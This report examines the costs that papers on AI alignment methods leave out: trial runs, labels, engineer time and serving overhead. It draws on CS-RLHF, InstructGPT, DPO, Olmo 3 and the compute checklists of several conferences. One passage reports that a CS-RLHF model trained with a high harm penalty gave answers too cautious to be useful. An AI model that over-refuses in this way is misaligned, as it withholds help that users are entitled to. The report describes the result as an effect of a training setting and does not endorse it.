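# Costs that machine learning papers on alignment methods leave unreported

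## What does a paper on an alignment method count as its cost?

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI model behave as its developers or users intend. For the language models behind chatbots, that usually means following instructions, avoiding made-up facts and refusing to help with serious harm. Most methods are applied after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and all training after that stage is called post-training. Researchers who propose a method compare it with other methods mainly on results, such as how often people prefer the model's answers or how many harmful requests the model fulfills. If they mention cost, they usually report the computing used for one training run.

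In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) report that a full training cycle of their method, CS-RLHF, took about 232 to 240 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The team used four at a time, so the cycle took about 60 hours. They also report that one component, a classifier of harmful answers, took three to five hours to train on four A100s. They say they labelled their data in-house and that computing was the primary expense. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour, the cycle would cost about $470.

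### Where the main kinds of method spend money

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method behind InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them (supervised fine-tuning). Contractors then rank several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. In the last step the language model writes answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO nudges the language model toward answers that score well. Formally, the last step looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

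$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone must choose before training, often by trying several values.

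RLHF therefore requires writers and rankers, the training of two networks, and text generation during training. Generation can use the most resources. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) metered the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the larger reasoning model, which learned from automatically checked answers, generation used 87 percent of the energy in its own share of post-training.

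Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model and the generation loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective and note that its best solution has a known form, in which $\pi(y|x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

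where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and is expensive even to estimate. Under the standard model of human preferences, though, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and $Z(x)$ cancels when one subtracts. That leaves a loss that a computer can evaluate directly on stored pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

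$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. The saving in computing is real. The pairs still cost money to collect, and here Rafailov and colleagues remark that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets. For anyone who can, the labels vanish from the bill because somebody else has paid for them.

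A safety classifier is a separate model that reads a request or an answer and estimates whether it is harmful. The CS-RLHF team made theirs by retraining the top six layers of a seven-billion-parameter chat model on answers that people had marked safe or unsafe. The team reports that this took only 12 to 20 GPU-hours. CS-RLHF uses the classifier as a training signal. A company that puts such a classifier between its model and the public must also run it on every request.

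Interpretability tools examine what happens inside a model. A simple example is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect something such as deception from the model's internal activations. Probes are cheap to train and run. Most of the cost is researchers' time, spent finding out what to look for and building examples of it. Much of that work has to be redone when the model changes, because another model has different internals.

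### What the CS-RLHF figure leaves out

CS-RLHF modifies an earlier method, Safe-RLHF, which trains one network to score helpfulness and another to score harm. (Both teams call the harm scorer a "cost model", but it doesn't measure money.) Safe-RLHF keeps adjusting the weight on harm during training. In CS-RLHF, Pandit and colleagues fix the weight in advance, partly to avoid the computation needed to adjust it. They chose 20 after trying several values. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, the model still gave unsafe answers to many jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get past safety training. At a fixed 30, every answer was safe, but many were too cautious to be useful.

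The GPU-hour figure includes the search for a good adaptive weight, because that search happens during the training run. Finding a good fixed weight still takes separate trial runs, which the cost statement omits.

The team also trained two hybrids, each combining half of CS-RLHF with half of Safe-RLHF, to find out which half was responsible for the results. Even if each hybrid took only half a full cycle, the two would double the computing. The statement leaves out the hybrids, failed runs, repeat runs and engineers' time. For the helpfulness scorer, the team reused the Safe-RLHF setup, which relies on human comparisons that the statement does not price.

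The dataset for the harm classifier has about 3,680 prompts with answers, and a human expert wrote and labelled some 2,280 of them. Computing cost $470, so the claim that GPU time was the primary expense holds only if the expert's work cost less than about 20 cents an example, or if in-house labour counts as free. Human judges also compared CS-RLHF with three rival methods on 1,172 prompts, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, which makes about 7,000 verdicts even with one judge per comparison.

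The last gap concerns use after training. Pandit and colleagues offer an optional safeguard in which the model writes ten answers, the two scorers grade each one, and only the best goes to the user. In a test on 80 prompts, 76 of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 49 for Safe-RLHF with the same safeguard. That is a large gain, but the safeguard requires the model to generate ten times as much text for every question.

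### Why alignment came to look cheap

The best-known cost figures for an alignment method come from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning of their largest model and 60 for the reinforcement learning version, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The two alignment stages add up to 1.8 percent of pretraining. People also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters. The team concluded that alignment was a modest expense and, for its customers' tasks, a better investment than training a larger model.

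This comparison with pretraining holds up well. The two figures do not list the reward model separately, but *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training it took about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, five orders of magnitude fewer than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the largest supervised model by trying five learning rates (the size of each training step). Five full-length trials would have used 24.5 petaflop/s-days, five times the stated figure but still under 1 percent of the compute for GPT-3's pretraining.

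The figures are much less useful to someone budgeting for a similar project. The team writes that data collection and experimental runs also cost only "a fraction" of what GPT-3 did, but gives no number for either. About 40 contractors worked on the project. The training data included some 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model, and labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each reward-model prompt. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, also cautions that the published figures compare training compute and leave out the human labels, so they do not describe the whole cost of post-training.

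The 1.8 percent figure also depends on comparing alignment with GPT-3's pretraining. That comparison was natural for OpenAI, which had paid for the pretraining. For a company that downloads an open model for free, alignment is the entire training cost.

The ratio has also changed since 2022, at least for reasoning models. Morrison and colleagues report that the final runs for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model took 1,120,912 GPU-hours. Post-training added 7,128 GPU-hours (0.6 percent) for the instruction-following version and 96,561 (8.6 percent) for the reasoning version. Both percentages are slightly low because the base figure includes a round of supervised fine-tuning that the two versions share. Not all of this post-training is alignment in the narrow sense, since much of the reasoning version's extra training is meant to make it better at hard problems.

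### The full ledger

A complete account of a method's cost has six entries:

**total = final run + development compute + repeat runs + labels + engineer time + (inference overhead × serving bill)**

The final run is the training run, or set of runs, whose results the paper reports. Development compute covers the project's other computing: pilots, tuning, failed runs, and ablations, in which researchers remove or swap one component to see what it contributes. Repeat runs use the same settings with a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, to show how much of a result is luck. They are loosely part of development compute, but this report lists them separately to avoid counting them twice. Inference overhead is the extra computing, delay or memory that the method adds to each answer. If it is expressed as a fraction of the normal cost, the operator's added spending over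 a period is that fraction times what it normally spends on answering users.

An alignment method can make a model worse at some tasks, but this loss isn't counted among the expenses because nobody is billed for it. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their model's scores on some standard language tests, and they call such a loss an "alignment tax".

Some of these costs recur more often than others. Learning the method, building it into a training system and writing instructions for labellers are roughly one-time costs for an adopter. Each new model requires another final run, some more tuning and any repeat runs needed to trust the result. Labelling falls in between because some labels stay useful longer than others. A judgment that a text is dangerous can be reused for several generations of models, while rankings of one model's own answers become less useful as later models write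 differently.

Only the last entry, the cost of serving, grows with traffic. It is also the easiest for an academic group to overlook in good faith, because a group with no users has no serving bill for overhead to increase. Choices that save money in training can raise this cost. The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) reports that adapters, small trainable modules inserted between a model's layers, can slow the model's answers by up to 40 percent. Low-rank updates, another economical way to train, add no delay if they are merged into the model's weights.

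### Rerunning, inventing and adopting

People who ask what a method costs may mean the cost of rerunning the reported experiment, the cost of inventing the method, or the cost of adopting it elsewhere.

| Entry | Rerunning the experiment | Inventing the method | Adopting it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | As stated | As stated | Depends on the adopter's model and data |
| Development compute | None | All of it | A new search over sensitive settings |
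| Repeat runs | Optional | As many as the team ran | Enough to trust the result |
| Labels | None, if released | All that the team collected | New ones where the rules, language or product differ |
| Engineer time | Getting the code to run | The whole project | Fitting the method to another system |
| Inference overhead | Negligible | Negligible | Paid on every answer |

A stated GPU-hour figure comes closest to the cost of a rerun. For CS-RLHF it may be a fair estimate, since the team released its code and data. But a rerun can need more than processors. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to run OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code. Part of the original data was corrupted or lost, so the engineers substituted similar datasets. The software was too old for A100 chips, and the job would run only on eight older V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory each,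 a configuration that only Amazon's cloud service offered.

Developing a model takes far more computing than repeating its final training run. Development took 82.2 percent of the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues counted for Olmo 3, excluding those spent generating synthetic data. For Moshi, a speech model, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) attributes less than 4 percent of the computing to training the final models and almost 14 percent to debugging and failed runs. Both projects built whole models, so these shares may not apply to a paper on a single method.

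It would usually be a mistake to scale an adopter's budget by a cost multiplier derived from such a share (the total divided by the cost the paper states), because an omission misleads an adopter only where the adopter must incur the same cost again. In the DPO stage of Olmo 3, development accounted for 97.1 percent of the computing because the team evaluated many candidate approaches. Somebody who adopts the finished recipe does not have to try the rejected approaches again.

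By that test, some of the gaps in the CS-RLHF statement matter much more than others. Pandit and colleagues used the two hybrid models to answer a scientific question, and an adopter can read the result without rebuilding the models. But an adopter would have to repeat the search for the penalty weight, because Pandit and colleagues say that the right value depends on the task. A bank or a hospital with its own idea of a harmful answer would also need new labels. The ten-answer safeguard added a few hundred answers to the test on 80 prompts, but a busy service would have to generate ten times as many answers as usual for as long as it kept the safeguard on.

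Other readers, such as a funder who wants to know how many new methods a budget will produce, need to know the hidden costs in full. Authors can supply much of what a funder needs, because experiment-tracking software already records most of it. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), a microscopy paper, lists 309 training attempts that used 17,506 accelerator-hours, including 1,283 on crashed runs and 445 on failed ones. Other tracked jobs brought the project's total to at least 23,091 hours, and some old records were no longer accessible. A laboratory that wanted to train the same models on its own cells could not tell from that total how many of the 309 attempts it would have to repeat.

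## How often are these costs reported, and have conference checklists helped?

Few papers include a record as full as DynaCell's list of 309 training attempts. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the organizers of several large ones now require authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility and ethics when they submit a paper. Some of the questions concern costs, and they are the closest thing the field has to a standard for reporting them.

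### What the organizers ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, devotes question 8 of its checklist to computing. *REFORM-3D* (2026), a medical imaging paper, reproduces the current wording with its authors' answers. Authors must say whether they give enough detail on hardware, memory and running time to reproduce each experiment. Under the accompanying guidelines, they should also state the computing used by each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the whole project needed more than the reported experiments did, for example because of preliminary or failed experiments.

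The guideline on the whole project is easy to skip because the yes-or-no question above it covers only the reported experiments. An author who documents those can truthfully answer "Yes" and leave out everything else. Even the guideline asks only whether the project used more computing than reported, not how much more. The same sentence could describe a project that used twice the stated amount or fifty times as much.

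NeurIPS also tells authors that answering "No" with a good reason is acceptable and generally not grounds for rejection. This lets a team safely admit that it could not afford repeat runs, but it also means that a team loses little by leaving out a figure.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Its shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, based its Responsible NLP Research checklist largely on the NeurIPS list of 2021 and two earlier NLP checklists. Four items bear directly on cost:

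- **C1:** whether the authors reported the number of parameters in their models, the total computing budget (GPU-hours, for example) and the hardware.
- **C2:** whether they discussed the experimental setup, including the search for hyperparameters and the best values found.
- **C3:** whether they gave error bars or similar statistics, and made clear if a number is a maximum, a mean or the result of a single run.
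- **D2:** whether they explained how they recruited and paid annotators, the people who label or judge data, and discussed whether the pay was adequate for where those people live.

AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference, asks authors whether their paper states the hardware and software they used, the number of runs behind each result, and the number and range of values they tried for each hyperparameter during development. It does not ask how long anything ran.

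| Entry in the ledger | NeurIPS | ACL | AAAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | Hardware, memory and time for each experiment, plus an estimated total | Total computing budget and hardware | Hardware and software, but not time |
| Development compute | Whether the project used more than the reported experiments | The search for hyperparameters | Number and range of values tried |
| Repeat runs | Error bars or similar | Error bars, and whether a figure is a mean, a maximum or a single run | Number of runs behind each result |
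| Labels | Instructions to workers and their pay | Recruitment and pay | No question |
| Engineer time | No question | No question | No question |
| Inference overhead | No question | No question | No question |

The checklist questions about pay come from research ethics and are meant to protect workers. An author who reports paying annotators a fair 15 dollars an hour has addressed the ethical concern, but readers still need the number of hours to calculate the labelling bill.

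AAAI's question about tuning is the most useful of these for someone adopting a method, because the number and range of values tried give a rough idea of how long a new search will take.

Four papers from the second half of 2026 answered "Yes" to the NeurIPS question. *REFORM-3D* points to a section with GPU types and counts, the duration of pretraining and approximate evaluation times. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* refers readers to an appendix on the experiments that needed considerable computing. The justification in *TF-PRVR*, a paper on video search, covers "the reported experiments". *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* names the GPU used and gives 120 GPU-hours for fitting probes. None of the four justifications mentions preliminary or failed experiments. Four papers are too few to give a rate, and none of them proposes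 an alignment method, but all four answers fit the question as NeurIPS worded it.

### How many papers give figures

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three ACL conferences held between 2020 and 2025 to see how common such details are. It used a language model to extract the GPU models and counts from each paper. On a hand-labelled test set, the extraction scored 0.93 out of 1 for GPU models and 0.88 for model and count together, so the totals should be roughly right.

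In 2020, about 30 percent of papers named a GPU model that the team could identify, and about 15 percent also gave the number of GPUs. By 2025, these shares had risen to about 57 and 49 percent. Among papers that named a GPU model, the share that also gave a count rose from half to about six in seven.

Some of the other authors had nothing to disclose. The collection includes every paper with an accessible PDF, and researchers who wrote a literature survey or only queried a commercial model over the internet may have used no GPUs of their own. The rate among papers with something to report must therefore be higher than 57 percent, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

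Readers can't calculate the cost of computation from the GPU model and the number of GPUs alone, because they also need the running time. A paper that reports using eight A100s could be describing a one-day run of 192 GPU-hours, which would cost about $380 at two dollars per GPU-hour, or a 30-day run of 5,760 GPU-hours, which would cost about $11,500.

In a smaller audit, Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that reported GPUs for any sign of how much the GPUs had been used, such as a duration or a number of runs. They found such information in 92 of the 240, or 38.3 percent. If the 240 papers were a random sample, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so most papers that name their GPUs don't indicate how much they were used. Over the whole study period, just under half of all papers named a GPU, which suggests that fewer than one in five both named a GPU and gave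 any sign of how much it was used.

The audit's standard is also generous. A paper passes if it mentions that one model trained for six hours, even if the project trained forty others. The audit measures whether a reader can begin to estimate the compute used in the final run, but not whether they can estimate the compute used during development.

Papers may report the cost of answering users even less often. *The Hidden Cost of AI Research*, a post on a peer-review forum by a user called root, cites a study in which 16.5 percent of papers disclosed GPU usage and 12.8 percent disclosed inference time. These figures are second-hand, and the definitions probably differ from those of Chen and colleagues, so the gap between 16.5 and 57 percent does not show that the findings conflict.

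### What authors answered at EMNLP 2025

Published checklists let readers compare what authors do with what they tell the organizers. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* that EMNLP, an ACL conference, would publish the checklist of every accepted paper. It reminded authors that reviewers had always used the checklists and that misleading answers could lead to rejection without review.

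Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected all 3,214 of these checklists, 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a companion track that generally takes papers with a narrower contribution or a less exhaustive evaluation. Each checklist has 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 answers. Five of the questions are parent questions, such as whether the team ran computational experiments, and the other 18 are sub-questions that apply only if the parent does. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A", and are supposed to support a "Yes" with a pointer to a section of the paper and a "No" with an explanation. Jinnath and Zhao used a language model to read the forms, checked 71 papers by hand and found three errors.

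Across all questions, main-track authors answered "Yes" 57.8 percent of the time, "No" 11.3 percent and "N/A" 30.9 percent. The section on experiments, which contains C1 to C3, was among those with the most "Yes" answers. C1, on computing, had one of the largest gaps between the two tracks, but the main track led by only about two percentage points. Jinnath and Zhao put the compliance rate for the section on annotators, which contains D2, at less than a third of the rate for the other sections.

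The low rate for annotators understates how often teams that paid annotators disclose the pay. Jinnath and Zhao calculate the shares over all main-track checklists, including those from teams that used no annotators and should answer "N/A". A more accurate rate would leave out those papers.

The high rate for C1 is more doubtful. The item combines the number of parameters, the total computing budget and the hardware in a single answer, so an author who reports only the parameters and hardware might well tick "Yes". The audit by Chen and colleagues suggests that many do. It covered papers from a longer period, so the two studies cannot establish how many "Yes" answers at EMNLP 2025 lacked a budget. But their results are hard to reconcile if most authors who ticked "Yes" had reported all three.

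Jinnath and Zhao had no time to check whether the sections that authors cited for a "Yes" contain the promised information, but they noticed some that didn't address the question. In 132 main-track checklists, authors cited the same few sections so often that verification would be laborious. *ConfReady* (2025), which presents a tool to help authors fill in checklists, notes earlier evidence that authors' answers don't always match their papers.

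Jinnath and Zhao assessed the explanations for "No" answers by counting words. Of 2,074 explanations on the main track, 44.9 percent were empty or had at most ten words, and about a tenth of the total were empty. They acknowledge that length is a crude test. An explanation such as "Single run only, because each run took nine days" is sufficient, though it has only nine words. The empty fields are harder to excuse. Explanations in the experiments section failed the test less often than those elsewhere, perhaps because authors had more to say about experiments.

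The study also counts contradictions, in which an author answers "No" to a parent question and "Yes" to one of its sub-questions, such as by reporting annotators' pay after answering that none were used. Jinnath and Zhao write in the abstract that 6 percent of all checklists contained contradictions, but in the body they find at least one in 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers (15.5 percent) and in 18.1 percent of Findings papers. Since each paper has one checklist, the combined rate should be about 17 percent. The body's figures are more useful because they include counts for each section. Such carelessness was fairly rare in the parts of the form that concern cost, with contradictions in the experiments section for 50 main-track papers (2.8 percent) and in the annotators section for 77 (4.3 percent).

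### Whether checklists raise reporting over time

Defenders of checklists can reply that habits change slowly and that reporting is improving. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), by Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge, offers the best evidence for a direct effect. It studied 10,405 anonymous responses to the checklist that the ACL conferences introduced in 2020, a forerunner of the current one. It found that authors reported more information after the checklist was introduced, including on efficiency and validation performance (how well a model does on data reserved for tuning).

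Magnusson and colleagues had checklist responses from both accepted and rejected papers, so they could relate answers to acceptance. Jinnath and Zhao had checklists only from accepted papers, but they could link each one to its paper and read the authors' explanations. Both studies found signs of inattention. According to Jinnath and Zhao, the earlier team found that some authors had answered "Yes" to every item or "No" to every item.

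The rise in GPU reporting between 2020 and 2025 also fits the optimistic view that checklists helped, but other changes could explain it. The data begin in the year the first checklist appeared, so there is no earlier trend to compare with, and there is no group of similar conferences without a checklist. Language models also grew over this period, and readers began wanting to know what hardware a method used so they could judge whether they could run it. Many authors might therefore have named their GPUs without being asked.

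Reporting has also improved most clearly for information that is easy to give. Authors can usually name their chip from memory, but adding up the hours of abandoned experiments takes work and produces a less flattering number. Neither study shows that authors now disclose more of their development compute. The checklists probably helped with the simple items, but there is little reason to expect reporting of the difficult ones to improve with time alone while authors can answer "Yes" without providing them.

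### CVPR asks for numbers

In 2026, CVPR, the leading conference on computer vision, required a Compute Reporting Form with every submission. Authors had to describe their hardware and complete a verification section, which the organizers expected to take five minutes, but the rest of the form was optional.

The *CVPR 2026 Compute Reporting Form* (2026) had an optional section for the compute needed to reproduce the main result, meaning the training and evaluation of the final model and the strongest rival. Another optional section covered total development compute, including all experiments, failed attempts and iterations. This separates the compute needed to rerun an experiment from the compute used to develop the method, which the checklists mostly fail to do. However, in the form's instructions, the organizers tell authors who made several training runs to report the final model. A team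 that completed only the mandatory part would disclose neither the reproduction compute nor the development compute.

The organizers promised never to show reviewers the data, to publish results only in aggregate, and to delete the link between each form and its paper six months after the conference. These promises make it safer to answer candidly, but they also mean that nobody can use the form to find out what a particular method cost to develop unless its authors publish their own copy.

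CVPR presented some results at the conference in June. *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (mlhonk, 2026), an attendee's newsletter, describes the main finding as a strong correlation between the number of GPUs and acceptance. *ResNet and YOLO Win Time-Tested Awards at CVPR 2026* (Machine Heart, 2026), a news summary, gives averages of four GPUs per researcher and 40 gigabytes of memory per project. CVPR had said in its program that a full report would follow, and the 2027 conference website gives the report's release date as 28 October, which means 2026.

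The findings in both accounts of the June presentation concern hardware, the only subject on which authors were required to answer. Neither account includes a figure for development compute or the number of teams that chose to report one, though these would be the important results for understanding the costs that papers leave out.

In mlhonk's view, the correlation between hardware and acceptance comes less from training larger models than from running more experiments, which improves the chance of finding something that works. If so, accepted papers tend to have more unreported experiments behind them than rejected ones. The correlation alone cannot establish this, since laboratories with many GPUs usually have other advantages, such as more staff. Hardware is a much weaker predictor of citations after acceptance. Chen and colleagues found that ten times as much reported GPU capability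 went with a rise of only about 3.5 percentile points in citations.

Teams that completed the sections on reproduction and development could compete for CVPR's efficiency prizes, which the organizers meant to judge partly on computing used per unit of improvement. This gave a team that found its method quickly more reason to fill in the sections than a team that went through 300 failed attempts. An average taken from the teams that volunteered would therefore probably understate the computing that research requires.

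### Why authors leave costs out

Researchers gain little in peer review from giving a full account of a project. Reviewers mostly judge whether a method is new and whether it works, and a full account can give them reasons for doubt. If a team tried 200 settings for its own method and five for the method it claims to beat, a reviewer may reasonably suspect that the extra tuning explains the gain. CVPR's organizers evidently expected authors to worry that disclosure would count against them, since they repeated that reporting would not affect acceptance and that nobody would be penalized for using a lot of computing.

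Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions with more "Yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. The answers themselves may not have helped, since careful teams probably write better papers and can also answer "Yes" more often. If the answers did help, an author could get the benefit by naming a GPU and would gain nothing extra by adding up the failed runs.

Poor records make it hard for some teams to report costs, especially when they share machines that nobody bills them for. The CVPR organizers suggest using cloud bills, cluster logs, records from experiment-tracking software, or training time multiplied by the number of GPUs, and they accept best estimates. A team starting a project today can set up tracking in advance, but it may be impossible to reconstruct the total for a project that began two years ago on a colleague's account, as the DynaCell team found with some of its older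 records.

Page limits explain less than authors sometimes suggest. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* allow eight pages, including figures and tables, and few teams would give up a results table to list crashed runs, but they can put that list in an appendix or supplementary material. Two of the four NeurIPS teams mentioned above put their computing details there, and a paragraph on failed runs would have fitted too.

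Companies have a stronger motive to withhold costs, because the amount a laboratory spends on tuning can reveal how it works and how quickly a competitor could catch up. But secrecy does not seem to account for most of the missing hardware details in NLP papers. Chen and colleagues tested whether they could predict which papers would report GPUs, and found that information about the authors' organizations and collaborations added little once they had allowed for year, conference and topic. The test covers only hardware, and companies may be more guarded about how long they ran it. It also leaves out work that companies never submit to a conference, such as alignment methods described in reports on their own websites, where no conference checklist applies.

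### Evidence on alignment papers

All this evidence concerns machine learning in general or a large subfield. Chen and colleagues, Magnusson and colleagues, and Jinnath and Zhao study NLP papers, and CVPR collected data on computer vision. None of them gives a separate reporting rate for papers on alignment methods.

The NLP figures are probably the better guide, because most current alignment methods apply to language models and many of the papers appear at the same conferences. But alignment researchers rely heavily on human judgments, so they should answer "N/A" less often to the questions about annotators, and missing information about pay and hours would matter more. They also train models often enough that most would have GPU time to report. It is unknown whether they report it more or less often than other NLP researchers.

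The cost statements for CS-RLHF and InstructGPT show that a paper can satisfy a checklist and still leave most of its costs unreported. CS-RLHF reports hours, which most of the 240 audited papers do not. Both papers lack figures for trial runs, but that omission would not prevent a "Yes" to the NeurIPS question. Both were discussed earlier because they contain cost figures, so they don't show how common such figures are.

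A proper count of how often alignment papers report these costs would not be difficult. Someone could take the alignment papers among the 3,214 from EMNLP 2025, read the section each team cites for checklist item C1, and record whether it gives the number of hours. For C2, they could record how many settings the team tried. The published checklists already link most answers to the relevant text.

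### How to get better figures

Jinnath and Zhao recommend three changes to the ACL form. The software should disable sub-questions when an author answers "No" to the parent question, authors should have to justify a "No" in writing, and written answers should have a minimum length. Disabling the sub-questions would remove the contradictions with almost no effort. A minimum length seems less promising, because authors can meet it without adding useful information.

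None of these changes would address "Yes" answers given without a number. For that, organizers would have to split items such as C1 and ask for quantities. CVPR's optional sections are an example of such a form. The burden appears modest, since CVPR's organizers estimated that the section on reproducing the main result would take 10 to 15 minutes. They gave no estimate for reporting development compute, which would take longer for a team without good logs.

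Conference organizers can also require a disclosure from every paper. CVPR 2027, for example, requires a statement on the authors' use of language models. The statement doesn't count toward the eight-page limit, and the organizers will reject a paper without it before review. Organizers could require a short statement of development compute in the same way.

The main objection to mandatory reporting fields is that nobody could verify the numbers. A team that wanted to look efficient could leave out half its runs, and a team with poor records could only guess. Researchers might also fill in the fields as carelessly as they tick mandatory boxes. These problems are serious for anyone who wants to rank papers by efficiency, and are a good reason not to base prizes on the form. They matter less for a reader who wants to know whether the computing left out of a paper was half the stated amount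 or thirty times that amount, because an honest estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is still useful for that.

Checking for omissions is easier than checking for accuracy. Two studies, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Jinnath and Zhao, used language models to read thousands of documents, with error rates low enough for this kind of work. A conference could run a similar check at submission and, if authors ticked "Yes" to C1 but gave no computing budget, ask them to add one. ConfReady already compares papers with checklists to help authors draft their answers.

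Conference organizers would still have to decide which numbers to request. Total development compute would be useful to a funder, but a list of the settings a team tried, with a line on the result of each, would be more useful to someone adopting the method. Such a list would often fit on half a page. Pandit and colleagues came close to providing one for the penalty weight in CS-RLHF, and an adopter with a similar task could use their results to skip much of the search.

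## How much computing lies behind the run that a paper reports?

The most detailed public figures are for the Olmo 3 family of models. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which the final runs took 1.49 million and development took 6.85 million, the 82.2 percent mentioned earlier. The cost multiplier is therefore 1/(1 − 0.822), or about 5.6. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the final runs cost about $3 million and the whole project nearly $17 million.

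Olmo 3 is also a useful example for studying alignment methods, because the team applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence and accounted for each separately. It did this for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, each in an instruction-following and a reasoning version.

### How the team measured it

All training and development ran on one cluster of Nvidia H100 chips in Texas. Morrison and colleagues logged the GPUs' power draw more than once a second, then multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and by 1.2 to cover cooling and other building overhead. They focused on energy, but GPU-hours are a better measure for a budget because cloud companies charge by the hour whether or not a chip is busy. The two measures give nearly the same result. Development used 80.9 percent of the GPU energy, so the total was 5.2 times what training alone used.

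Separating development runs from final runs takes some judgment. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the team ran one stage of supervised fine-tuning twice, at two learning rates, and merged the results. Each run took about 9,000 GPU-hours, and both count as final because both went into the released models. If the team had kept only the better one, the other would have counted as development.

The total excludes generating synthetic training data, which the team did on a different supercomputer with AMD chips. That took 4.87 million hours, but hours on those chips are not equivalent to H100 hours. Carbon emissions allow a rough comparison. Morrison and colleagues attribute 675 tonnes to generating data and 647 tonnes to all the final runs. Including data generation would raise the multiplier, measured by emissions, to about 6.3.

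### Post-training compared with pretraining

The multiplier varies widely between stages. The multipliers in the table below are calculated from the team's GPU-hours. Mid-training means further training on selected data after the main pretraining run.

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | All runs (GPU-hours) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,481,054 | 39.9 |
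| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 299,635 | 14.1 |
| DPO | 1,947 | 67,269 | 34.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | 12.3 |
| **The three post-training stages** | **138,382** | **1,779,534** | **12.9** |
| **Whole project** | **1,485,329** | **8,335,040** | **5.6** |

The multiplier for post-training alone is 12.9, more than twice the figure for the whole project. Post-training experiments used 1.64 million GPU-hours, more than all the final runs combined, including pretraining.

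Leaving out development therefore understates how much computing post-training uses relative to pretraining. For Olmo 3, post-training accounts for 9 percent of the GPU-hours in the final runs but 21 percent in the whole project. OpenAI's figure of 1.8 percent for InstructGPT also came from final runs. If development had shifted that ratio as much as it did for Olmo 3, the true figure would be just under 5 percent, which would still support the conclusion that alignment took a modest amount of computing.

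DPO has the highest multiplier of the post-training stages but used by far the fewest GPU-hours, because its final runs were so small. The four runs averaged under 500 GPU-hours, so trials took little compute. Reinforcement learning has a lower multiplier, but its development took 1.3 million GPU-hours, about twenty times as many as DPO took.

The difference matters to anyone choosing between the two kinds of method. In this project's final runs, reinforcement learning used 59 times as much computing as DPO. With development included, it used 21 times as much, so counting only the final runs overstates DPO's advantage almost threefold. The comparison is loose because Olmo 3 used the methods in sequence for different purposes, and its reinforcement learning relied on automatically checked answers instead of human preferences.

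Part of the cost of reinforcement learning was for idle GPUs. The GPUs that updated the model were idle about 75 percent of the time while other GPUs generated the answers to learn from. This was true even after considerable engineering work, including a way of grouping answers of different lengths that avoided an estimated 54 percent waste. A team with less efficient software could follow the same recipe and use more GPU-hours than Morrison and colleagues report, both in the final run and in every trial before it.

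### Has the share risen since 2025?

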